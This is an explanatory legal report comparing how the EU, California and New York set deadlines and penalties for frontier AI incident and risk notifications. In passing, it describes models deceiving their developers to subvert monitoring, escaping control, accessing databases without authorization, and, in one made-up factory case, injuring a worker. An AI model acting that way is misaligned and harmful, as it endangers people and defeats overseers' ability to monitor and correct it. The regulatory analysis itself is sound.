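# Penalties and enforcement for late or missing frontier AI risk notifications

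## What must be notified, to whom and by when

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* describes them as systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many applications. Three laws require the companies that develop these models to report to a public authority within a set time: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each report, or notification, concerns either a model's risk level or an incident in which a model played a part. A required notification is late if the company sends it after the deadline, and missing if the company never sends it.

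### Which models and which companies

All three laws identify models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The thresholds are 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in the two states. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290.

In the EU, the duty to notify covers any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model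 and places it on the EU market) may argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it still has to notify.

It is unclear how long the EU's 10^25 threshold will last. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission change it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update. In May 2026, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still listed the threshold as "currently under review". The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on safety had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass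 the threshold within a few years. If it stays at 10^25, the Commission will have many more deadlines to monitor than the drafters expected.

California and New York use almost identical definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) both define a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute, so it can have duties before the model is finished. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar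 year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but both states' penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers.

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations therefore triggers European duties but no state ones. Coverage also depends on location. The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and exempts universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no equivalent location requirement or university exemption.

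### The duties

| Duty | Who owes it | Recipient | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notice that a model meets, or will meet, the systemic-risk condition (Article 52) | Provider | European Commission | Without delay, and at most two weeks after the condition is met or it becomes known that it will be | 2 August 2025 |
| EU: serious-incident report (Article 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2025 |
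| California: critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| California: incident posing imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Any frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| California: summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | 1 January 2026 |
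| New York: critical safety incident report | Any frontier developer | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |
| New York: incident posing imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Any frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery | 1 January 2027 |
| New York: summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developer | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | 1 January 2027 |

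Article 55 requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page. Specific deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission and the member states have accepted as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. A company that signed the Code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Code allows for "exceptional circumstances". The signatory must also send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is open, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A provider outside the Code has no fixed deadline for incident reports, so a dispute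 would depend on whether the delay was "undue".

The states' list of reportable events covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

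If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft alone does not meet the first definition in either state. Under the Code, the same theft is a cybersecurity breach with a five-day deadline. Nobody can call a notification late without first establishing that the event was notifiable, which can be difficult in Europe too. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

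The quarterly summaries cover what a company has found about the models it uses internally, which may be more capable than any it sells. California lets a developer choose a different schedule by telling the state in writing, so the developer has some say over when its summary is late. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the office to agree to the change.

### Who receives the notifications

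The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The Commission can use these powers to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model.

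In California, developers notify the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up a reporting channel, review what developers send, and publish anonymized totals each year from January 2027. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It cannot penalize anyone; only the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

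New York gives the work to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Here too the attorney general brings the lawsuits, and the office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general where appropriate. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, so the office will know who they are. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot use those requests to check the date on a report.

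Late notification matters for safety because none of these bodies can act on a danger it doesn't know about. Until the notification arrives, Cal OES has nothing to pass to the agencies that could warn people, and the Commission has no reason to inspect the model or order a fix. California's legislature gave much the same reason when it passed SB 53, saying that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The first incident report under the Code also includes the provider's recommendations for what the AI Office should do, which become less useful the longer the report is delayed. Signatories must settle their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and in any case two weeks before release, so a late Article 52 notice also pushes back the four-week deadline.

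### When the clock starts

Most of the room for argument lies in the event that starts the clock.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the provider to notify "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger can come long before the first, because training takes considerable planning, including the advance allocation of compute, as the recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page explains. A company that reserves enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would struggle to claim that it didn't know the model would pass 10^25 until the day it did.

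New York's incident-reporting rules differ from California's as a result of open bargaining. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had proposed to follow California by giving developers 15 days to report and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline instead, and a duty that begins once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The current clause starts the clock when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or has "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

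A made-up case shows how far apart the dates can fall. On 1 March 2027 a machine at a factory injures a worker. On 4 March engineers at a developer find logs which strongly suggest that the company's frontier model, acting outside anyone's control, sent the machine its commands. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. On 20 March an internal investigation confirms that the model sent the commands.

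- New York's deadline is 7 March, three days after the logs gave reasonable grounds for belief.
- Under the Code the deadline is 19 March, if a well-founded suspicion on 4 March counts as becoming "aware of the involvement" of the model.
- California's deadline is either 19 March or 4 April, because SB 53 does not define "discovering". The earlier date follows if the logs were the discovery, the later one if the confirmation was.

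If California's notification period is read as starting at the later point, a developer can postpone its deadline by investigating slowly. New York's wording mostly prevents this, but it raises a new question about what the engineers knew and when, which can be answered only from the company's internal records.

### Late, missing, incomplete and misleading

A notification can go wrong in four ways, and the laws treat them differently.

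Neither state has a separate penalty clause for late reports. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) covers a large frontier developer that "fails to report an incident as required", and SB 53 has nearly identical wording. Because the deadline is part of what the law requires, a developer that reported on day 20 could argue that it did report, but that defense seems weak. The clause covers both late and missing reports and leaves the court to distinguish them by the severity of the violation.

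If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified under Article 52 of the AI Act, it can classify the model as one by its own decision. The states have no equivalent fallback for unreported incidents, though both must let the public report incidents through the same channel as developers. An authority that receives no incident reports cannot tell from their absence whether no incidents occurred or some went unreported.

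Incomplete notifications get the mildest treatment, which is reasonable because a company that has 72 hours to report will not know everything. Both states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model, and both let the developer file an amended version later. The Code similarly leaves the root-cause analysis out of the first report, and signatories must record which details they do not yet have. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sums up the duty as one to report what is known, "not to know the unknowable immediately". An unfinished investigation is therefore a poor excuse for a late report. However, an Article 52 notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, so an email giving only the model's name would not be enough.

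A notification can be on time but misleading, and New York and California cover this with a separate ban. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) and its Californian counterpart, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not misstate its compliance with its own published safety framework. Both states exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which protects an honest first report that turns out to be wrong. Neither state excuses a developer that missed the deadline in good faith. In Europe, the explicit rule against "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" is in Article 91, which governs answers to the Commission's requests. It applies once the Commission has requested information,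 which it will seldom do about an incident that no one has reported.

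## The penalties in EU, California and New York law

A company that misses a notification deadline in the EU risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. In California and New York, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. The European Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine, and the company can challenge the decision in court. In the two states, the attorney general has to sue, and a court sets the penalty.

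### The European fine

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, a fine may not exceed 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover "in the preceding financial year" or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is no minimum fine. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

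For a company that grows quickly, the cap depends heavily on which year counts as the "preceding financial year". If a provider turned over €5 billion in the year before it missed a deadline and €20 billion in the year before the Commission fined it, the cap would be €150 million based on the first year and €600 million based on the second. The second year fits the wording better, because the cap limits what the Commission may impose at the time of its decision. EU competition law uses a similar formula and normally counts the last full year before the decision.

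It is less clear whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" without mentioning parent companies or affiliates, whereas California and New York expressly include affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large. For an AI laboratory inside a much bigger technology group, counting the group's turnover could raise the maximum fine many times over.

The fine applies to any infringement of the Act's "relevant provisions", including those on the Article 52 notice and the Article 55 incident report. It also applies when a provider ignores the Commission's request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model for evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission requested. A provider that sends its notification late and then misleads the Commission about the reason has therefore committed two infringements.

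Proving that an incident report was late is difficult because the Code of Practice's fixed deadlines are not provisions of the Act. A signatory that reports a serious cybersecurity breach on the eighth day has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but to fine the signatory, the Commission would still have to find that eight days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. The five-day deadline would be good evidence, since the signatory accepted it as a way to comply.

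When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Signing presumably helps a provider that honestly tried to follow the Code, but a provider that promised to report within five days and took fifty days would have a weak claim to leniency.

#### Counting the two weeks

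Article 52 has a fixed limit of two weeks, so lateness should be easier to establish there. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, start time periods under the AI Act on the working day after the event. If a model passes the compute threshold on Friday 4 September 2026, the two weeks start on Monday 7 September and the last day for the notice is Monday 21 September. Counting from the Friday would make it 18 September. Article 52 also requires notification "without delay", so a provider that had everything ready on 7 September could not safely wait for the last day.

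The same regulation treats a digital document as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgment. A document does not count as received if the file is unusable, contains malware or carries a signature that the Commission cannot verify, although the sender gets a chance to fix the problem. A notice filed on the last evening and acknowledged the next morning could therefore count as late. It is debatable whether these rules apply to Article 52 notices, because the regulation's stated subject is model evaluations and fining proceedings. A careful provider would file a few days before the deadline.

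#### Fault, amount and procedure

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". This requirement should rarely prevent a fine related to the compute threshold, since providers plan their training compute in advance.

A provider can more easily defend a late or missing incident report. If a customer's staff were injured and nobody told the provider, a provider with a sensible monitoring system may have done nothing wrong. If the customer wrote to the provider and the message sat unread for a month, the provider was probably negligent. A provider might also argue that it knew the facts but honestly thought the event was not reportable. That argument may succeed for the first few providers that try it, because the criteria for serious incidents are still unsettled, but it will become weaker as the Commission publishes guidance or decisions.

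When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate and dissuasive. A longer delay can therefore increase the fine, but the Act contains no formula for how much, so a provider cannot calculate in advance what a second month of delay would add.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes. The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file under confidentiality terms.

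A provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 does not require the Commission to publish its fines. It provides only for sharing information "as appropriate" with the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

The European Commission seems likely to use fines sparingly. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an explanatory page on the start of enforcement, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where those talks are not enough. A provider that notifies ten days late for the first time would therefore probably face a dialogue rather than a fine.

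### Whether fines can grow by the day

A penalty that grows with each day of delay gives a company that is already late a reason to report sooner. Article 101 does not provide for such a penalty, though the EU texts are untidy enough to cause confusion on this point.

The first sentence of Article 101 empowers the Commission to impose only "fines", but a later sentence lists the factors for setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". A periodic penalty payment accrues for each day, or other unit of time, that a company fails to comply. The implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. Neither text gives the Commission the power to impose such payments on a model provider, and neither sets a daily rate or a starting date, so the phrase looks like a leftover from drafting. The Commission could argue that the Act implies the power, but a court is unlikely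 to accept a penalty that has no rate and no clause creating it.

A recent change to the Act further weakens that argument. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the AI Office in charge of certain AI systems, including most that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, a new Article 75c expressly allows periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It lists what the payments may compel and counts them from a date fixed in the decision. The legislators could have written a similar provision for models but did not.

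For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €2.7 million a day. Daily payments at the 5% rate would take 219 days to add up to 3% of a company's annual turnover, whatever its size.

The daily payments under Article 75c enforce decisions that the AI Office has already made, such as a formal demand for information or an order to correct a breach. Even these payments do not run from the day a report was due. They matter here mainly for companies that supply both a model and a chatbot built on it. The AI Office can impose a daily payment if such a company refuses to answer a formal demand about the chatbot, but the Commission can impose only a fine if the company refuses to answer one about the model.

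The California and New York clauses that cover incident reports don't set daily penalties either. A court may treat a longer delay as a more severe violation, but the penalty cannot exceed the cap.

### How long the Commission has to act

The Commission has five years to fine a provider. Under the implementing regulation, the period runs from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends.

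The second rule matters most for notifications. Suppose a notice was due on 21 September 2026 and the provider sent it on 21 March 2027. If the breach lasted until the provider sent the notice, the Commission has until 21 March 2032. If the breach was complete once the deadline passed, the Commission has until 21 September 2031. The first reading is more convincing, because a provider that misses the two-week limit still has to notify. On that reading, the five years do not begin until the provider fulfils its duty to notify, so it cannot escape a fine by withholding the notice until the period runs out.

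The Commission can also restart the five-year period by requesting documents, requesting access to a model, issuing an invitation to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. The outer limit is ten years, plus any time the case is before the Court of Justice. In the example above, a request for documents in January 2032 would extend the period to January 2037, and no later request could extend it beyond 21 March 2037 unless the case went to court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

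In October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on similar draft procedural rules for the separate AI systems regime. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the draft lists six investigative steps that would each restart a five-year period for fines, again with a ten-year limit.

The penalty clauses in California and New York set no limitation periods, so each attorney general would have to follow their state's general rules on how soon the state must sue.

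### Breaches before August 2026

Under Article 113, providers' duties start one year before the Commission's power to fine them. As reproduced in the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the article applied the chapters on general-purpose models and penalties from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which contains that power.

Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation settles whether the Commission can now fine a provider for something it did during the gap. That probably depends on whether the breach had ended.

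If a provider's notice was due in September 2025 and it sent the notice in December 2025, the argument against a fine is stronger than the argument for one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offense was committed, and no fine applied in December 2025. The case for a fine is that the duty was binding, the Act had been public since July 2024 and the provider knew that fines were coming. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission look back five years and does not exclude conduct before August 2026. However, a five-year limit on using a power does not show that the power covers conduct from before it took effect.

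If a provider had still not sent its notice on 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine it at least for the period after that date, because it continued to break the law after Article 101 took effect. It is uncertain whether the earlier months can count toward the "duration" of the infringement.

For models released before August 2025, which have until August 2027 to comply, a missing notification may not yet be a breach.

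The Commission can also now ask providers about the gap year. If a provider answers falsely in late 2026 about what it knew in 2025, the Commission can fine the false answer as a new infringement, even if it cannot fine the original delay.

### European measures other than fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine under Article 101. The provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding.

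Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but it oddly omits Articles 52 and 55. The Commission therefore has no express power under Article 93 to tell a provider to send an overdue notification. It can get much the same result by demanding the information under Article 91 or, where the missing notice concerns a model's risk class, by classifying the model itself.

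Even before it opens proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market, which is its strongest measure. The implementing regulation allows this and other interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. A missing notification could be enough for that finding. Lateness alone would not make the case urgent, but if a provider hid a dangerous model, the Commission could block its launch, which might well cost the provider more than the fine.

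### The state penalties

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it "fails to report an incident as required", fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document", makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, or breaks its own published safety framework. A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders the developer to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

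The provision on documents covers the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Because the document has to be "compliant", a developer that sends an empty or badly incomplete summary on time can be penalized in the same way as one that sends nothing.

Severity is the only factor California lists for setting the penalty. A court would presumably impose a smaller penalty for a report filed two days late than for one never filed, and a larger one for a delay that left people in danger. The clause gives no examples, and there is little case law.

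The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* covers the same failures and also ties the penalty to severity, with a cap of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the RAISE Act and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm from an incident. That argument would not help much with a late report, because a developer that showed a customer's recklessness caused an injury would still have had to report the incident within 72 hours.

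#### Smaller developers

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer can break the reporting rule without facing those penalties.

A start-up with $200 million in revenue last year might raise $3 billion from investors and spend much of it on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It would be a frontier developer and would have to report critical safety incidents. But it would not be a large frontier developer, because investment is not revenue and its revenue is below $500 million. Neither penalty clause would apply if it never reported an incident.

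The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until 1 January 2028. Throughout 2027, it could run one of the most widely used models in the country without facing either state's penalty.

Regulators often try to spare small companies, which makes sense for paperwork such as quarterly summaries. It is harder to defend for incident reports, because the danger depends on the model, and a small company's frontier model took as much compute as a large company's. The EU makes no such exception and could fine a small company up to €15 million. In California, the attorney general might also try to use the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

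### What counts as one violation

Neither state defines "violation", although both penalty caps depend on it. The most natural reading is that each unreported incident is one violation, because the clauses penalize a developer that fails to report "an incident". Four unreported incidents would then have a combined cap of $4 million in California.

An attorney general might argue that each day of delay is a separate violation, but a court would probably reject the argument. Legislatures that want penalties to accrue daily usually write that into the statute, and neither clause contains such wording. If the argument succeeded, the cap would apply to each day, and a report 60 days late could bring a penalty of up to $60 million in California.

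Counting several violations from one incident is more realistic. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, someone is badly hurt, and people remain in imminent danger. If the developer tells nobody, it misses both the 24-hour report to an appropriate authority and the later report to the state office. Suppose it also leaves the related risks out of its next quarterly summary, breaks an incident procedure in its own framework, and publishes a false statement about its safety record. In California, the attorney general could claim five violations, with a combined maximum penalty of $5 million. The developer would argue that some of these are the same failure, and the court might agree to merge them.

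In New York, the meaning of "subsequent" is also unclear. It could cover any later violation, or only one that comes after a court has already penalized the developer. If a company hides four incidents before anyone notices, the first reading allows $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in all. The second reading allows $4 million, the same as in California. The wording favors the first reading, since the clause does not mention an earlier judgment. The clause also does not require the two violations to be of the same kind, so a missing quarterly summary could raise the cap for a later missing incident report.

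EU law has a milder version of the problem. Article 101 does not specify whether the 3% cap applies to each infringement or to all the infringements in one decision, so a provider that failed to notify for two models might face one cap or two. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, a second cap would raise the maximum fine by €600 million.

### Whether the authority must prove fault

The European rule applies only to intentional or negligent violations. The California and New York clauses contain no wording about the developer's state of mind, so on their face an attorney general only has to show that the developer had to report and failed to do so in time. An honest mistake about the date would not be a defense, though a court could treat the violation as less severe.

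The developer's knowledge still matters in California and New York because it starts the reporting period. In California, a developer that never discovers an incident never misses the deadline. This gives developers an incentive to monitor their models less, since a company that monitors closely will discover more incidents and owe more reports. New York's reasonable-belief test narrows the problem, but the developer must still have the facts that support the belief.

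EU law deals better with a company that chooses not to look for incidents. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them, so a provider with no working system for finding incidents may already have infringed the Act through negligence.

To see how the rules combine, suppose the company in the factory example reports to all three authorities on 1 June 2027. Its engineers found the logs on 4 March, and its investigation confirmed the cause on 20 March.

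- In New York the report is 86 days late. The attorney general has to prove that the logs supported a reasonable belief on 4 March. The cap is $1 million if this is the company's first violation.
- In California the report is 74 or 58 days late, depending on which date counts as the discovery. The cap is $1 million either way.
- In Europe the report is 74 days past the Code's deadline if the company is a signatory. The Commission has to find that the delay was undue and at least negligent. With a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million.

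None of the three caps would change if the company had waited until December or had never reported. Only the European text expressly makes the length of the delay a factor in setting a fine below the cap. If the company had earned $400 million in the previous year, it would owe nothing under either state's penalty clause.

### How the state caps fell

Both states' bills originally had much higher maximum penalties. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million, ten times the final cap. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law lowered these to $1 million and $3 million.

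New York lowered its cap for a first violation to match California's, which fits Governor Hochul's wish to follow California on the reporting rules. New York kept its threefold increase for repeat violations in the negotiations. California has no such increase, so a company that offends more than once faces a higher penalty in New York.

The amendment makes the most difference for repeated concealment. If every violation after the first counts as "subsequent", the maximum penalty for the four unreported incidents described above fell from $100 million under the version the legislature first passed to $10 million under the amended law.

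Illinois is a third state with penalties of this kind, and it uses New York's figures of $1 million and $3 million.

### The penalties compared

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can face the penalty | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only |
| Maximum | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
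| What sets the amount | Nature, gravity and duration; proportionality; commitments made | Severity | Severity |
| Fault | Intention or negligence | No requirement in the clause | No requirement in the clause |
| Daily accrual | No | No | No |
| Time limit for action | Five years from the end of the breach; ten at most, plus time in court | None in the clause; general state rules | None in the clause; general state rules |
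| Who imposes it | European Commission, with review by the Court of Justice | Court, in a suit by the attorney general | Court, in a suit by the attorney general |
| Other measures in the same law | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model; interim measures | None in the penalty clause | None in the penalty clause |
| In force | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

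## How a regulator could learn that a deadline was missed

To penalize a late notification, an authority usually has to establish that a notifiable event happened and when the developer knew about it. Most outside sources can prove only the event. In the factory example, the injured worker knows on 1 March that a machine hurt her, and a good investigator might trace the machine's commands back to an AI model. But nobody outside the company can see that its engineers found the logs on 4 March.

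The exact date when a developer learned of an incident matters less if it never reports the incident. If newspapers describe an incident in April and Cal OES still has no report in December, the developer has missed its 15-day deadline on any plausible view of when it found out. An authority needs a precise date only to show that a report came a few days or weeks late. Once an incident is public, a company that never reports it is therefore easier to catch than one that reports three weeks late. The late reporter is easier to catch while the incident is still secret, because its report gives the authority something to investigate.

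### The developer's own documents

California may not be able to tell from an incident report whether it was filed late. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The reporting form must include the date of the incident, but it does not have to include the date of discovery. If a report about an incident on 1 March arrives on 1 June, the developer may be 77 days late, or it may have discovered the incident the week before. A California Legislature analysis of the bill described the deadline as "within 15 days of the incident". Under that rule, Cal OES could have identified a late report from the form alone.

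Cal OES could fix much of this itself by asking on the form when and how the developer discovered the incident. SB 53 lists what the form must include but does not rule out further questions. A developer that gave a false date might also break the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

A regulator can also find missed reports by reading what developers publish. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, often in a system card, a long technical document about the model's tests and behavior. Suppose a system card describes how a model deceived its developer during internal use, and Cal OES has no report of it. If the episode meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, the card proves that it happened and that the developer knew about it by the publication date. Developers may redact these documents to protect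 trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

A large developer's safety framework can also help to establish when the company knew about an incident, because SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Suppose a company's framework requires staff to review every serious alert within two days, and a serious alert went off on 4 March. If the company denies that it knew anything by 6 March, it comes close to admitting that it ignored its own framework, and that violation carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report. A company can avoid this problem by writing a vaguer framework.

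The best evidence of what a company knew is in its internal logs, tickets and messages. SB 53 has no rule on how long developers must keep them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to the National Law Review.

### Victims, customers and researchers

People harmed by a model are often well placed to prove that the event happened. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on how California could implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. The owner of such a database may have access logs that date the intrusion to the second, but the logs might not identify the model or the company behind it. The intrusion also might not be notifiable in California, since most of the state's incident categories require death, injury or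 very large losses.

A victim can create evidence of the developer's knowledge by reporting the incident to the developer. If a hospital emails a company about a dangerous malfunction, the company will struggle to claim that it only learned of the problem a month later. SB 53 makes this easier by requiring every transparency report to include a way to contact the developer. In New York, a detailed complaint with logs attached might create a reasonable belief that an incident occurred and start the 72-hour deadline. In California, the developer could argue that it had received an unverified complaint and had not yet discovered an incident.

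Companies that build products on a model see its problems in their own systems and usually write to the supplier about them. In the EU, these "downstream providers" can lodge a formal complaint. If the European Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, its implementing regulation requires it to hear the complainant before closing the case.

Outside researchers can sometimes reproduce a dangerous behavior, which may help explain an incident by showing what the model can do. But this does not establish what the model did on a particular day or whether the developer had already seen the behavior.

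None of these people can easily find out whether the developer has reported. Incident reports are exempt from records requests, and according to CalMatters (2025), even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. Cal OES's anonymized annual totals will help little unless the total for a year is zero, in which case a victim who knows of a qualifying incident will know that a report is missing.

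Anyone who suspects that a report is missing can still tell the state in confidence, through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But under the law, Cal OES "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, so it does not have to read a tip about an incident that the developer has hidden.

### Employees

An engineer on an incident-response team knows what happened and when the team found out, and may know whether the company sent a report. A regulator is unlikely to get all three facts from any other source without formally demanding them.

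LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how California protects employees who report a missed notification. The state's general whistleblower statute covers any employee who tells the government about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. SB 53 made it illegal not to report a critical safety incident, so the statute now protects employees who report that failure. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are also protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

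Employees can call a hotline run by the attorney general. If a covered employee sues over retaliation, they must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

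Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which creates dated records. If an employee used the channel to describe an incident on 10 March and the company replied on 10 April, the company could hardly claim to have discovered the incident in May.

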